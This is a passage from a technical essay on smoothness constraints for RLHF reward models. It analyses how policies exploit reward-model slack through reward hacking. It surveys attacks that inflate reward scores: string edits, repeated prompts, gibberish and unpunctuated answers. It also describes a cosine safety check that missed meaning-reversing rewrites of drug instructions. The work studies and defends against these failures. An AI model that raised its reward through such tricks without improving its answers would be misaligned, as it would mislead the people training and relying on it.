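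Encoders learn to place texts on the same topic close together, and a sentence and its negation share a topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical to it in meaning, but eight of nine encoders placed the original closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close.

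Cao then compared negations with sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent, the original was closer to its negation than to its paraphrase about half the time. For pairs rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases. These encoders therefore place a negation about as far from the original as a loose paraphrase.

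Adding harmless words to a sentence can move its vector further than reversing its meaning does. Kersting and colleagues tested a sentence from US regulations saying that funding "may be available". Its cosine with the original was 0.96 when the phrase became "may very well be available" and 0.98 when it became "may not be available". *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the text embeddings of models that match sounds with descriptions. In one family of models, adding or removing a negation changed the similarity only 0.30 times as much as replacing one sound with another. In another model, the ratio was 0.12.

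### Separating wording from meaning

These comparisons mix differences in meaning with differences in wording. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. An encoder that registered both wording and meaning could still fail such a comparison, because the difference in wording is so much larger.

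Frias therefore crossed the two factors. Each original sentence has four kinds of partner, as in these made-up examples for "Do not take this medicine with alcohol":

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instruction** | "Never take this medicine with alcohol" | "Avoid drinking while you are on these tablets" |
| **Opposite instruction** | "Do take this medicine with alcohol" | "A beer with your tablets is fine" |

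The usual comparison is between the bottom-left and top-right cells. In this comparison, cosine got every pair the wrong way round in 13 of 18 tests (nine encoder set-ups on two tasks), giving an AUROC of 0. Comparing within columns keeps the amount of shared wording fixed, and the AUROC then ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases with the same overlap. The better encoders therefore detect reversals, but differences in wording affect cosine more. In the same data, cosine separated high from low word overlap with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

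This does little to help a reward model, because a policy's responses won't have matched wording. Frias also audited a working safety check that raises an alarm when the cosine between a rewritten instruction and the original is below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, whose cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Replacing "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" in a longer sentence gave a cosine of 0.9608. Results were weakest for changing "must" to "should" and for altered quantities, and nearer to chance for negation.

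Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the best threshold depends on how many words the two texts share. Neither the best encoder nor a correction for word overlap helped on the audit's rewrites. The correction reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the development texts but 0.533 on the separately written ones. The audit is small, with ten pairs per cell and one annotator.

The instructions to give and to withhold the drug have a cosine of 0.9608, which is a distance of 0.28. If giving the drug instead of withholding it changes the true reward by 1, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 1/0.28, or about 3.6. One of the faithful rewrites in the audit had a cosine of only 0.869, which is a distance of 0.51. With L at 3.6, the constraint allows scores for these two wordings of the right instruction to differ by about 1.8, which is more than the true difference between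 the right instruction and its opposite.

### Information that cosine barely uses

The embeddings do contain the information that cosine misses. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, studied the difference between positive and negative film reviews, which is closely related to negation. Across eleven encoders, a linear classifier on the vectors identified the sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy, but the average cosine between two reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments. In the four encoders with reported figures, the direction that separates positive from negative reviews held 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance. A classifier can put all its weight on that direction, but cosine adds up all directions, so the others, which hold at least 93% of the variance, outweigh it.

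Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found the same split in CLIP, which matches images with text. Adding "not" moves a text vector in a fairly consistent direction, whatever the object. But when the query is "no X", where X is an object, an image without X outscores one with X only 11% of the time. Six versions fine-tuned on negation or sentence structure also stayed far below 50%. When the team used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that the object is present, and computed 1 − p outside the model, the figure rose to 88.7%.

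A developer could therefore keep the encoder and change the distance. Cao gives larger weights to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy on a three-way test of negations and antonyms from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so the training examples have to resemble the cases the developer cares about.

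Moghadasi trained a small network on top of each encoder to bring reviews with the same sentiment together. This increased the sentiment gap in cosine at least sevenfold, but agreement with human ratings of general similarity fell by 38 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Joining the new vector to the old one reduced that loss to 2 to 12 points.

These repairs give some directions more weight than others, as Olson and colleagues' learned distance for individual fairness does, but they work for only one known attribute at a time. A reward model would need suitable weights for negation, quantities, hedges, factual errors and anything else that affects the true reward.

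### Equal meaning, unequal value

Even a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing would give the wrong constraint when the reward should depend on wording. "You can eat it without risk" is a better answer than a rambling paragraph with the same content. A blunt refusal and a kind one may convey the same information but deserve different rewards. If the prompt asks for one sentence, a three-sentence paraphrase fails the task.

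Wu and colleagues' reWordBench compares rankings rather than raw scores because a change that preserves meaning can still affect quality. For example, quotation marks around a response don't change its meaning but arguably make it worse. If the benchmark adds them to both responses, the quality of each should drop by about the same amount, and the better response should still rank higher. The benchmark can therefore include changes of style without assuming that style doesn't matter.

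But a ranking test can miss a bonus that a reward model gives for style. Suppose the model adds 3 points to any response in quotation marks. Both responses in a transformed pair get the bonus, so their order doesn't change and the model passes. During policy training, however, a response in quotation marks would score 3 points higher than the same response without them, and the policy would learn to add them. Wu and colleagues found transformations that hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, and they warn that this could make training unstable. Testing for such a bonus requires comparing the raw scores of y and ỹ, and then deciding how much of the difference the change in style justifies.

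Their training loss does compare raw scores, so it assumes that paraphrases deserve equal scores, an assumption their benchmark avoids. Asking the paraphraser to maintain the style makes this assumption safer. Paraphrasing only the prompt, as Jeung and colleagues do, is safer still, because the response being scored stays the same and its value can't depend on how someone worded the request. But in a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing responses.

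### Which equivalence suits which task

**Factual answers.** Two short responses can be treated as equivalent if they give the same answer to the prompt, which is easier to check than whether they mean the same thing. A program can extract "76" from a sentence, a formula or a box and compare the values. This comparison ignores formatting, which affected scores in the format-swapping test. In the original data, every correct solution had its answer in a box and every wrong one had it after a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones. For longer answers, developers can check entailment one claim at a time, with separate tests for numbers, units, negations and words such as "must" and "should". Clarity and tone then need a separate score to which the invariance does not apply.

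**Code.** Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, but some changes always preserve equivalence, such as consistently renaming variables or removing comments and code that never runs. Developers can apply these changes to every program before scoring it, which would remove the misleading comments and appended code shown in the table above. For other pairs, they can run tests, although passing the same tests doesn't prove equivalence. A program with one-letter variable names and no spaces does the same job as the original, but a person who has to maintain it would rightly prefer the more readable original, so it makes sense to require invariance only for the correctness score.

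**Open-ended writing.** Most of a poem's value is in its wording, so a constraint should not force a poem and its prose summary to have the same score. A constraint based on meaning also misses pairs of poems that are equally good but about different things. Developers can still require the score to stay the same under changes that readers can't see, such as lookalike letters and doubled spaces. For other changes, it is better to pair texts that people who have read both judge equally good than texts judged to have the same meaning.

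## Checking whether smoothness under one distance carries over to another

Developers often want a reward model that gives similar rewards to texts with similar meanings, but smoothness is easier to impose under embedding distance or edit distance. Whether such a constraint also ensures smoothness under meaning depends on how large that distance can be relative to the distance in meaning.

### The transfer rule

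Take two distances, d_1 and d_2, and suppose that d_1(y,y') ≤ C · d_2(y,y') for every pair of responses. If a reward model has Lipschitz constant L under d_1, then

|r(x,y) − r(x,y')| ≤ L · d_1(y,y') ≤ L · C · d_2(y,y'),

so its constant under d_2 is at most L·C. The smallest C that works is the largest ratio d_1/d_2 over all pairs, which is the comparison constant from d_1 to d_2. If some pair is at distance zero under d_2 but not under d_1, no finite C works.

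The bound L·C cannot be lowered without knowing more about the model. Let y_0 and y_1 be the pair with the largest ratio of d_1 to d_2, which is C, and consider a reward model that gives every response y the score L·d_1(y_0,y). This model satisfies the constraint under d_1 by the triangle inequality. It gives y_0 a score of 0 and y_1 a score of L·d_1(y_0,y_1) = L·C·d_2(y_0,y_1), so its constant under d_2 is exactly L·C.

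The same kind of model provides a counterexample when C is infinite. Let d_1 be edit distance in words, L be 1 and y_0 be "The answer is 43". The model gives y_0 0 points and the equally correct "17 plus 26 comes to 43" 5 points. It satisfies the edit constraint, but no constant makes it smooth under a distance based on meaning. Another model may happen to be smooth under both distances, but the edit constraint doesn't guarantee this.

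The rule also needs an L that holds for every pair. *TDRM* (2025) measures the smoothness of reward models that score a solution step by step. It divides the change in score between neighbouring steps by a measure computed from their hidden states, then averages these ratios. An average can be small even when one ratio is large. If 999 pairs have a ratio of 0.01 and one pair has a ratio of 50, the average is only 0.06. The average may help to compare two models, but it can't replace L in the transfer rule.

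### The constants in the arithmetic example

Of the three answers to "What is 17 + 26?", A is correct, B is the same sentence with 48 instead of 43, and C rewords A. For each pair of distances, the three pairs of answers give three ratios, and the largest is the comparison constant.

| Smooth under | Carried over to | A to B | A to C | B to C | Comparison constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Embedding | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 10 |
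| Embedding | Edits | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Edits | Meaning | 1 | infinite | 6 | infinite |
| Meaning | Edits | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Embedding | Meaning | 0.1 | infinite | 0.6 | infinite |
| Meaning | Embedding | 10 | 0 | 1.7 | 10 |

A model whose score changes by at most 0.1 per word edit has a constant of at most 0.1 · 10 = 1 under the made-up embedding. The transferred constraint is a little weaker than the original because it allows the scores of A and C to differ by up to 1 · 0.6 = 0.6, while the edit constraint limits the difference to 0.5.

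The constants 10 and 0.12 depend on the unit of the embedding. If every vector were twice as long, they would be 5 and 0.24. Their product is 1.2 in any unit, and it would be 1 if the two distances were proportional. Khot and Naor define this product as the distortion in *Nonembeddability theorems via Fourier analysis*. A distortion of 1.2 means that distances in the made-up embedding are nearly proportional to edit distances on these three responses, so replacing one with the other would change little.

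The constant is infinite when edit distance is divided by meaning distance, and 1 when meaning distance is divided by edit distance. The difference comes from paraphrases such as A and C, which are five edits apart but have the same meaning, giving 5/0 in the first direction and 0/5 in the second. The constant of 1 also holds for texts in general if the meaning distance is always 0 or 1, because two texts that differ in meaning must be at least one edit apart. In theory, a model that is smooth under meaning distance is therefore also smooth under edit distance.

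### Finite constants that are too large

That guarantee is nearly worthless. Under a meaning distance of 0 or 1, L must be at least the score gap between the best and worst responses. If that gap is the whole range of the scores, the transferred constraint allows a single edit to change the score by the full range. In general, a transferred constraint restricts a pair only if L·C·d_2 is smaller than the range of the scores. The guarantee looks stronger in the arithmetic example because the scores of its best and worst responses differ by only 1.

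The tokenizer bounds for GPT-2 have the same problem. The tighter one gives a comparison constant of about 12 million token edits per character edit, so a limit of 0.1 points per token edit would become 1.2 million points per character edit. If the policy can split the same string into tokens in several ways, the constant is infinite, because different token sequences can have the same characters. Making the hidden states more alike isn't a reliable fix, because Wolf and colleagues found that a language model can represent two splits of a text similarly and still respond to them differently.

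We can work out both constants for the norm on input embeddings. Suppose any two different token vectors are between 1 and 2 apart, and responses have 400 tokens.

- **From the embedding norm to token edits.** Inserting one token at the front can change the vector at nearly every position by up to 2. The norm then changes by up to about 2 · √400 = 40, so the constant is about 40. A limit of 0.1 points per unit of embedding distance allows about 4 points per edit.
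- **From token edits to the embedding norm.** Replacing every token with a neighbour at distance 1 can take 400 edits but moves the sequence by only √400 = 20, so the constant is 400/20 = 20. A limit of 0.1 points per edit allows 2 points per unit of embedding distance.

The distortion is about 800 and grows in proportion to the length of the response. Much of it comes from comparing the sequences position by position, which an encoder that maps a whole text to one vector doesn't have to do.

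### Limits on any encoder

No encoder can make a Euclidean norm closely match edit distance. Consider a response with two slots, each filled by one of two words, in which no word occurs twice. The four versions form a square in which neighbouring corners are one edit apart and opposite corners two.

In Euclidean space, the squared diagonals of any quadrilateral add up to at most the sum of its four squared sides. If the longest side has length s, the shorter diagonal is therefore at most √2·s. The texts at the ends of the longest side are one edit apart, so the constant from embedding to edits is at least s. Those at the ends of the shorter diagonal are two edits apart, so the constant from edits to embedding is at least 2/(√2·s). The product of the two constants is therefore at least √2, wherever the encoder places the four texts.

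With n slots, the versions form an n-dimensional cube, and the same kind of argument shows that the distortion is at least √n. This is Enflo's theorem, for which Khot and Naor give a short proof. For a response with 100 slots, the distortion is at least 10, however many dimensions the vectors have. *Embedding the Ulam metric into ℓ1* (Charikar and Krauthgamer, 2006) uses the theorem to show that embedding strings of n distinct characters into Euclidean space requires a distortion of order √n.

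Repeated characters complicate the argument because they allow shortcuts. The strings 0101 and 1010 differ in all four positions but are only two edits apart. *Constant Rate Isometric Embeddings of Hamming Metric into Edit Metric* (Bhattacharya, Dey and colleagues, 2025) rules out these shortcuts by placing fixed bits between the variable ones. It maps each string of n bits to a string of 8n bits, so that the edit distance between two new strings equals the number of positions in which the original strings differed. Strings of 8n bits under edit distance therefore contain an n-dimensional cube, and their Euclidean distortion is at least √n. For strings of 800 bits, n is 100 and the bound is again 10.

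A developer could instead choose the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The cube fits into this norm without distortion, but edit distance as a whole doesn't. Khot and Naor proved a lower bound on the distortion that grows roughly like √(log n) for strings of n bits, and Krauthgamer and Rabani raised it to order log n in *Improved lower bounds for embeddings into L1* (2006). Their proof combines single-bit changes with shifts of the whole string. Each shift takes at most two edits but can change many positions.

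*Low distortion embeddings for edit distance* (Ostrovsky and Rabani, 2007) gives a construction with distortion 2^O(√(log n · log log n)), which grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any power of n. *Almost Linear Size Edit Distance Sketch* (2024) still describes this as the best known result, so the gap between the bounds remains wide.

For strings without repeated characters, Charikar and Krauthgamer achieve distortion of order log n with a simple encoder that has one coordinate for each pair of characters, equal to 1 divided by the gap between their positions. However, the constants in the proof make this bound weak at ordinary response lengths. For 200 symbols the bound is nearly 300, while placing all texts at equal distances from one another gives a distortion of 200.

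These theorems restrict a developer less than they may seem to. They concern the worst pairs among all possible strings, and a policy produces only some of those strings. They also limit the product of the two constants, so one constant can be small if the other is large. For example, an encoder that maps every text to the same point has a constant of 0 from embedding to edits. Smoothness under that encoder guarantees smoothness under edits, but only because it forces all scores to be equal.

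### An experimental test on reward models

For large reward models, nobody has a useful proof that smoothness carries over, so the remaining option is to train for smoothness under one distance and attack the model under another. Tamber and colleagues did this with a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They added one of five penalties to the ordinary training loss:

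- **Embedding ball.** They moved the token embeddings one step in a harmful direction, within a small Euclidean ball, and added the loss at the new point.
- **String edits.** They made one random change to characters or words and penalized any rise in the score.
- **Token swaps.** They did the same with a token replacement chosen using the model's gradient.
- **Inserted sentences.** They added an unrelated sentence to the response and again penalized any rise.
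- **Paraphrases.** They penalized the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, which another language model had written.

They trained a separate version for each penalty at each of three strengths, and chose the medium strength to minimize the loss on held-out preference data. A combined version used every penalty except the paraphrase penalty, at strengths taken from the separate versions.

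Tamber and colleagues took 100 attack prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one chosen and three rejected responses per prompt. They kept only prompts on which every model under test initially ranked the chosen response highest. In three of the four attacks, a program edited each rejected response until it scored above the chosen one. The edits were random string changes, token swaps guided by the gradient, or word swaps suggested by a language model. The program could take up to 512 steps and score 256 variants at each, for a total of up to about 131,000. In the fourth attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and counted any rise in the response's score as a success.

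The table gives the attacks' success rates at medium training strength.

| Added training | String edits | Token swaps | Word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Embedding ball | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
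| String edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Embedding-ball training and paraphrase training did little against string edits. With 300 rejected responses, the difference between 93.3% and 92.7% is only two responses. However, the attacks needed more steps on average. Counting each failed attack as 512 steps, the average was 98 without added training, 128 after paraphrase training, 148 after embedding-ball training, and 256 after training on string edits.

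The ball in the medium version had a radius of 2⁻¹³, or about 0.0001. That is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest distance between tokens in BERT-tiny, so the ball probably contained no other text. Training inside it still made attacks with real edits somewhat slower, which is weak evidence that smaller gradients help between tokens too. But training on the edits themselves helped far more.

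Tamber and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between training strength and the number of steps an attack needed. A value near 1 means stronger training reliably made attacks harder.

| Added training | String edits | Token swaps | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Token swaps | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Embedding ball | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
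| Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Training on one kind of edit carried over well to other kinds. At the highest strength, training on string edits cut their success rate to 29.7%. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was slightly higher with this training than without it (63.6% against 63.3%). The strongest embedding-ball training left the success rate of string edits at 85.7%, slightly worse than the weakest embedding-ball training (84.3%).

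Smoothness under edits carried over less well to inserted sentences. The correlation between training strength and the success of inserted-sentence attacks was −0.17 for string edits and −0.28 for token swaps, where a negative value is an improvement. For embedding-ball training it was 0.07, which is very slightly worse. An inserted sentence is many edits long, so a limit per edit lets the reward change much more than it could for a single typo.

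### What the success rates measure

Most of these penalties are only stand-ins for a Lipschitz constraint. The penalties for string edits, token swaps and inserted sentences are one-sided. For a response y and an edited version ỹ, they have the form

max(0, r(x,ỹ) − r(x,y))².

If a typo raises the score by 2, the penalty is 4. If the typo lowers the score by 10, the penalty is zero, although a Lipschitz constraint with a small L would forbid the drop. A one-sided penalty on every possible text would restrict score changes in both directions, because the reverse of any edit is also an edit. But training starts from real responses and edits them, so it rarely includes the reverse edits.

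One-sided penalties make sense against an attacker, who gains only from higher scores. They also let the score fall when an edit damages a response, which reduces the risk of excessive invariance. But they don't stop the model from giving very different scores to two equally good responses. Only the paraphrase penalty directly limits score differences in both directions.

The success rates don't measure the Lipschitz constant L either. If the chosen response leads by Δ and an attack overtakes it after k edits, L must be at least Δ/k per edit. A model can therefore withstand more edits because it is smoother or because it gave the chosen response a larger lead. Ordinary training may affect both. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, with no known adversarial training. String edits succeeded in 86.0% of cases against the 1-billion-parameter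 model, 57.3% against the 3-billion one and 84.0% against the 8-billion one. They succeeded less often against the 3-billion model than after the combined training, but much more often against the 8-billion one.

Some successful attacks may not be reward model errors, because hundreds of edits can change the true reward. This is most likely for word swaps, which produce fairly readable text. In one published example, an unsafe response that outscored a refusal had gained a statement that such content is illegal. The success rates of 96% to 99% for word swaps therefore probably overstate how often the reward model is wrong, though genuine improvements probably don't explain most of the successes.

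### Why paraphrase training did better on fixed transformations

In reWordBench, paraphrase training roughly halved the reward model's loss of accuracy on conversations, even under transformations it had not trained on. Paraphrase training had almost no effect against the attacks of Tamber and colleagues. The two results are compatible, mainly because the benchmark's transformations are fixed in advance, while the attacks search for whatever raises the score.

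Suppose that 1% of the variants of a rejected response score above the chosen one, and that training halves this to 0.5%. A test with one random variant then finds half as many failures. But the probability that a search through 1,000 independent variants finds at least one failure falls only from nearly 100% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) to 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). The actual attacks were stronger than this search because each step built on the best variants so far. Wu and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, expected attacks tailored to a model to do more damage than their own transformations.

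A small search for successful string edits can make a model look much more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a model that scores documents for a query, heavily on string edits. In a small search of up to 128 steps with 64 variants each, string edits then succeeded in 9.3% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary retriever. With the full search, the rates were 78.0% and 99.7%.

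Paraphrases also cover too few texts. Generated paraphrases are only a small sample of each meaning class, and string edits often turn a response into broken text that isn't a paraphrase of anything. A reward model that gave the same score to every text in a meaning class could still give any score to the enormous range of broken texts. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a search outside natural language found texts that a top-ranked reward model almost always scored above reference answers from GPT-5.

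Search doesn't fully explain the result, because paraphrase training also generally gave little benefit when Tamber and colleagues measured how often a single edit raised the score. Their penalty may have been too weak. The medium version gave it a weight of 1/1,024, while Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10. The weights aren't directly comparable, since the scores are on different scales and the main losses differ. Within the range that Tamber and colleagues tried, more weight didn't help. String edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases at the lowest weight and 92.3% at the highest. Running this search on Wu and colleagues' own model would settle how much the weight matters, but nobody seems to have done so.

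### Effects on policy training

Training a policy is also a kind of search, so Tamber and colleagues tested whether the combined method helps during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an ordinary reward model of the same size and against versions with the combined penalties, using two values of β, the weight on the Kullback-Leibler penalty. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, presenting each pair in both orders.

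| Comparison | β | Won | Lost | Average advantage (scale −2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model against no training | 0.01 | 55.5% | 39.2% | 0.29 |
| Ordinary reward model against no training | 0.02 | 52.5% | 40.3% | 0.21 |
| Combined (medium) against ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% | 0.07 |
| Combined (medium) against ordinary | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% | 0.10 |

The combined method produced better answers by a small but statistically significant margin, and its policies tended to stay closer to the reference model. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in reward hacking. That is plausible, but they didn't track the true reward during training, so they couldn't observe directly whether the score diverged from the quality of the answers.

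Better accuracy might explain part of the gain, since the medium version was right on 67.8% of benchmark comparisons and the ordinary reward model on 66.9%. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the high-strength version's policies beat the ordinary model's by about as much as the medium version's did. The high-strength version was hardly more accurate than the ordinary model, at 67.1%, and had a slightly higher loss on held-out preferences.

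## When the gap lets a policy raise its score without improving

A loose constraint is harmless until the policy exploits it. If a reward model scores one good answer five points above an equally good one, the error does no harm as long as the policy never writes the favoured answer. A loose constraint leads to reward hacking under three conditions: some change to the responses must raise the score without raising the true reward, the policy must produce responses with that change often enough for training to reinforce them, and the advantage must last until somebody updates the reward model.

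### From slack to behaviour

The policy that maximizes the training objective, E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), has a simple form,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a trick adds δ points to a response's score and nothing to its true reward. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a response with the trick, relative to an equally good one without it, by e^(δ/β). Under edit distance, δ can be as large as L times the number of edits that the trick takes. The table assumes L = 0.05 per word edit, β = 0.1, and a trick that the reference model uses in one response out of 1,000.

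| Word edits in the trick | Largest δ | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the trick after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 148 | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A developer should therefore compare the slack with β, not with the range of the scores. One point looks modest on a scale from −10 to 10, but here it is ten times β, and the trick takes over. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the general version. The true reward lost by training on an imperfect reward model depends on e^(error/β), so it grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. (The growth has to level off once nearly every response contains the trick.)

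However, training can only reinforce what the policy samples. With 256 samples per step and 1,000 steps, a trick that appears in one response out of 1,000 would turn up about 256 times even if training didn't make it more frequent. A trick with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never turn up.

Many texts with high reward scores are very unlikely under a language model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2 chat. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 2 chat, but would raise its average score by only about 0.02.

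A policy can also reach unlikely text in stages, if each stage raises the score. A Lipschitz constraint may even make this easier. With L = 0.05, each edit changes the score by at most 0.05, so a text that scores 5 points above the policy's usual response is at least 100 edits away. Some of the texts in between must also score higher than usual. If the policy sometimes writes them, training can move it toward the high-scoring text in steps, whereas it might never have found that text if the ones around it had scored no higher than usual.

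An update to the reward model removes the trick's advantage only if the new comparisons contain the trick. If 0.1% of responses use it, 1,000 new pairs include about two examples. The policy has already learned the trick by the time it is common enough to show up clearly in the data.

### Far from known responses

Suppose a reward model gives sensible scores r_1, …, r_m to some known responses y_1, …, y_m to a prompt. If the model is L-Lipschitz, every other response y satisfies

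r(x,y) ≤ min over i of [r_i + L · d(y,y_i)].

This ceiling is the lowest that the constraint guarantees. Each term in the minimum is an L-Lipschitz function of y, so their minimum is too. A reward model could therefore equal the ceiling everywhere, match all the known scores and still satisfy the constraint. With L = 0.05 per word, a response 200 edits from the nearest known one can score up to 10 points above it.

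The constraint would also allow a score 10 points lower. Real reward models presumably give scores between these two limits, but optimization moves the policy towards texts whose scores are closest to the upper limit. Preference data often contain only two responses to a prompt, so most of what a policy could write is far from both.

A policy can still raise its score without improving when the distance is bounded. Sentence vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the constraint allows a score at most 2L above any known score. But in the example of giving or withholding a drug, L had to be about 3.6 to allow a true difference of 1. A response can then score up to 7.2 points above a known one, over seven times the difference the constraint was meant to preserve.

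Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find such texts. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target r_1 and a second model r_2. If a response scores above the ordinary policy's average under r_1, the adversarial policy receives r_1 − λ·r_2, with λ above 1. Otherwise it receives r_1 minus a large constant. It therefore learns to write responses that score high under r_1 and very low under r_2.

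They attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge 50 results per method. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored the attack's text above another response that people preferred. For comparison, they also tried synonym swaps and a policy trained against the targeted model for three times the best number of steps.

| Target | Synonym swaps | Over-trained policy | Adv-RM | A text that Adv-RM found |
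|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% | The prompt, repeated |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% | An answer without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues tried only about 100 swapped versions of each response, so the low rates for synonym swaps don't show that these models are smooth. Tamber and colleagues ran a much larger word-swap search, which nearly always succeeded against other reward models.

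Adv-RM selects texts by how much reward models disagree about them, so whether those texts are far from good answers depends on the distance used. A repeated prompt is far from a good answer in both words and meaning. Turning gibberish into a good answer takes as many edits as the gibberish has words. But restoring the punctuation of a 200-word answer that lacks it might take only 25 character edits and would hardly alter its meaning, so a tight constraint under either distance would keep the two versions' scores close. That helps if the missing punctuation is the only thing wrong with the answer.

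Bukharin and colleagues then targeted the third condition for hacking by updating the reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one, retrained the model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Ordinary policy training against the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial texts were too alike. The procedure took three times the computation of ordinary training, and it can't find errors that both reward models share.

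### What a KL penalty adds

The ceiling rises with distance, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from going far. Together with an edit-distance constraint, it gives a bound on the policy's total gain in score. Suppose responses have n tokens, the reference model draws each token independently of the others, and replacing one token changes the score by at most L. Then every policy π satisfies

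E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ L · √(n · KL/2),

where KL is the divergence of π from the reference model. The proof has three steps:

1. For any t > 0, t·(E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) ≤ KL + log E_ref[e^(t(r − E_ref[r]))]. This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any two distributions.
2. Reveal the reference model's tokens one at a time and track the expected final score. Because the tokens are independent, each one can move this expectation only within an interval of width L. By Hoeffding's lemma, it adds at most t²L²/8 to the logarithm, so n tokens add at most t²nL²/8.
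3. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most KL/t + t·nL²/8. The value of t that makes this smallest is √(8·KL/(nL²)), which gives the bound.

With L = 0.05, n = 400 and KL = 10, the bound is 0.05 · √2000, or about 2.24 points. The edit constraint alone allows 400 · 0.05 = 20 points. The KL limit alone doesn't help. For scores with a range of 20, the same argument gives a bound of 20 · √(10/2), or about 45 points, which is larger than the range.

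Marton's transportation inequality gives the same number more intuitively. *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels* (2015), an information theory paper, states the inequality, by which one can pair the policy's responses with the reference model's so that they differ in at most √(n·KL/2) positions on average. Here that is 45 of the 400 tokens, each worth at most 0.05 points. The reference model's tokens have to be independent, but the policy's can depend on each other in any way.

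*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a more general bound of √(2σ²·KL). It requires the scores of the reference model's responses to be sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Under the assumptions above, σ² = nL²/4. Mroueh also proved, under mild conditions, that best-of-N selection has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 64 this is 3.17, so best-of-64 selection could gain at most 1.26 points in the example.

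A bound of 2.24 is fairly loose, because a lead of 2.24 points means a predicted win rate of 90% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The bound also applies to every gain in score, deserved or not. To limit undeserved gains to 0.1, L would have to be about 0.002, and then no single-token correction could raise the score by more than 0.002 points.

A policy can come close to the limit with changes that are hard to notice. Suppose each of the reference model's tokens has a 50% chance of being in a favoured class, such as words typical of a confident style, and the reward model adds 0.05 points for each one that is. Raising that chance to 61% produces a KL divergence of about 10 and gains the full 2.24 points, yet the style of any one sentence changes only slightly.

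### Dependent tokens and heavy tails

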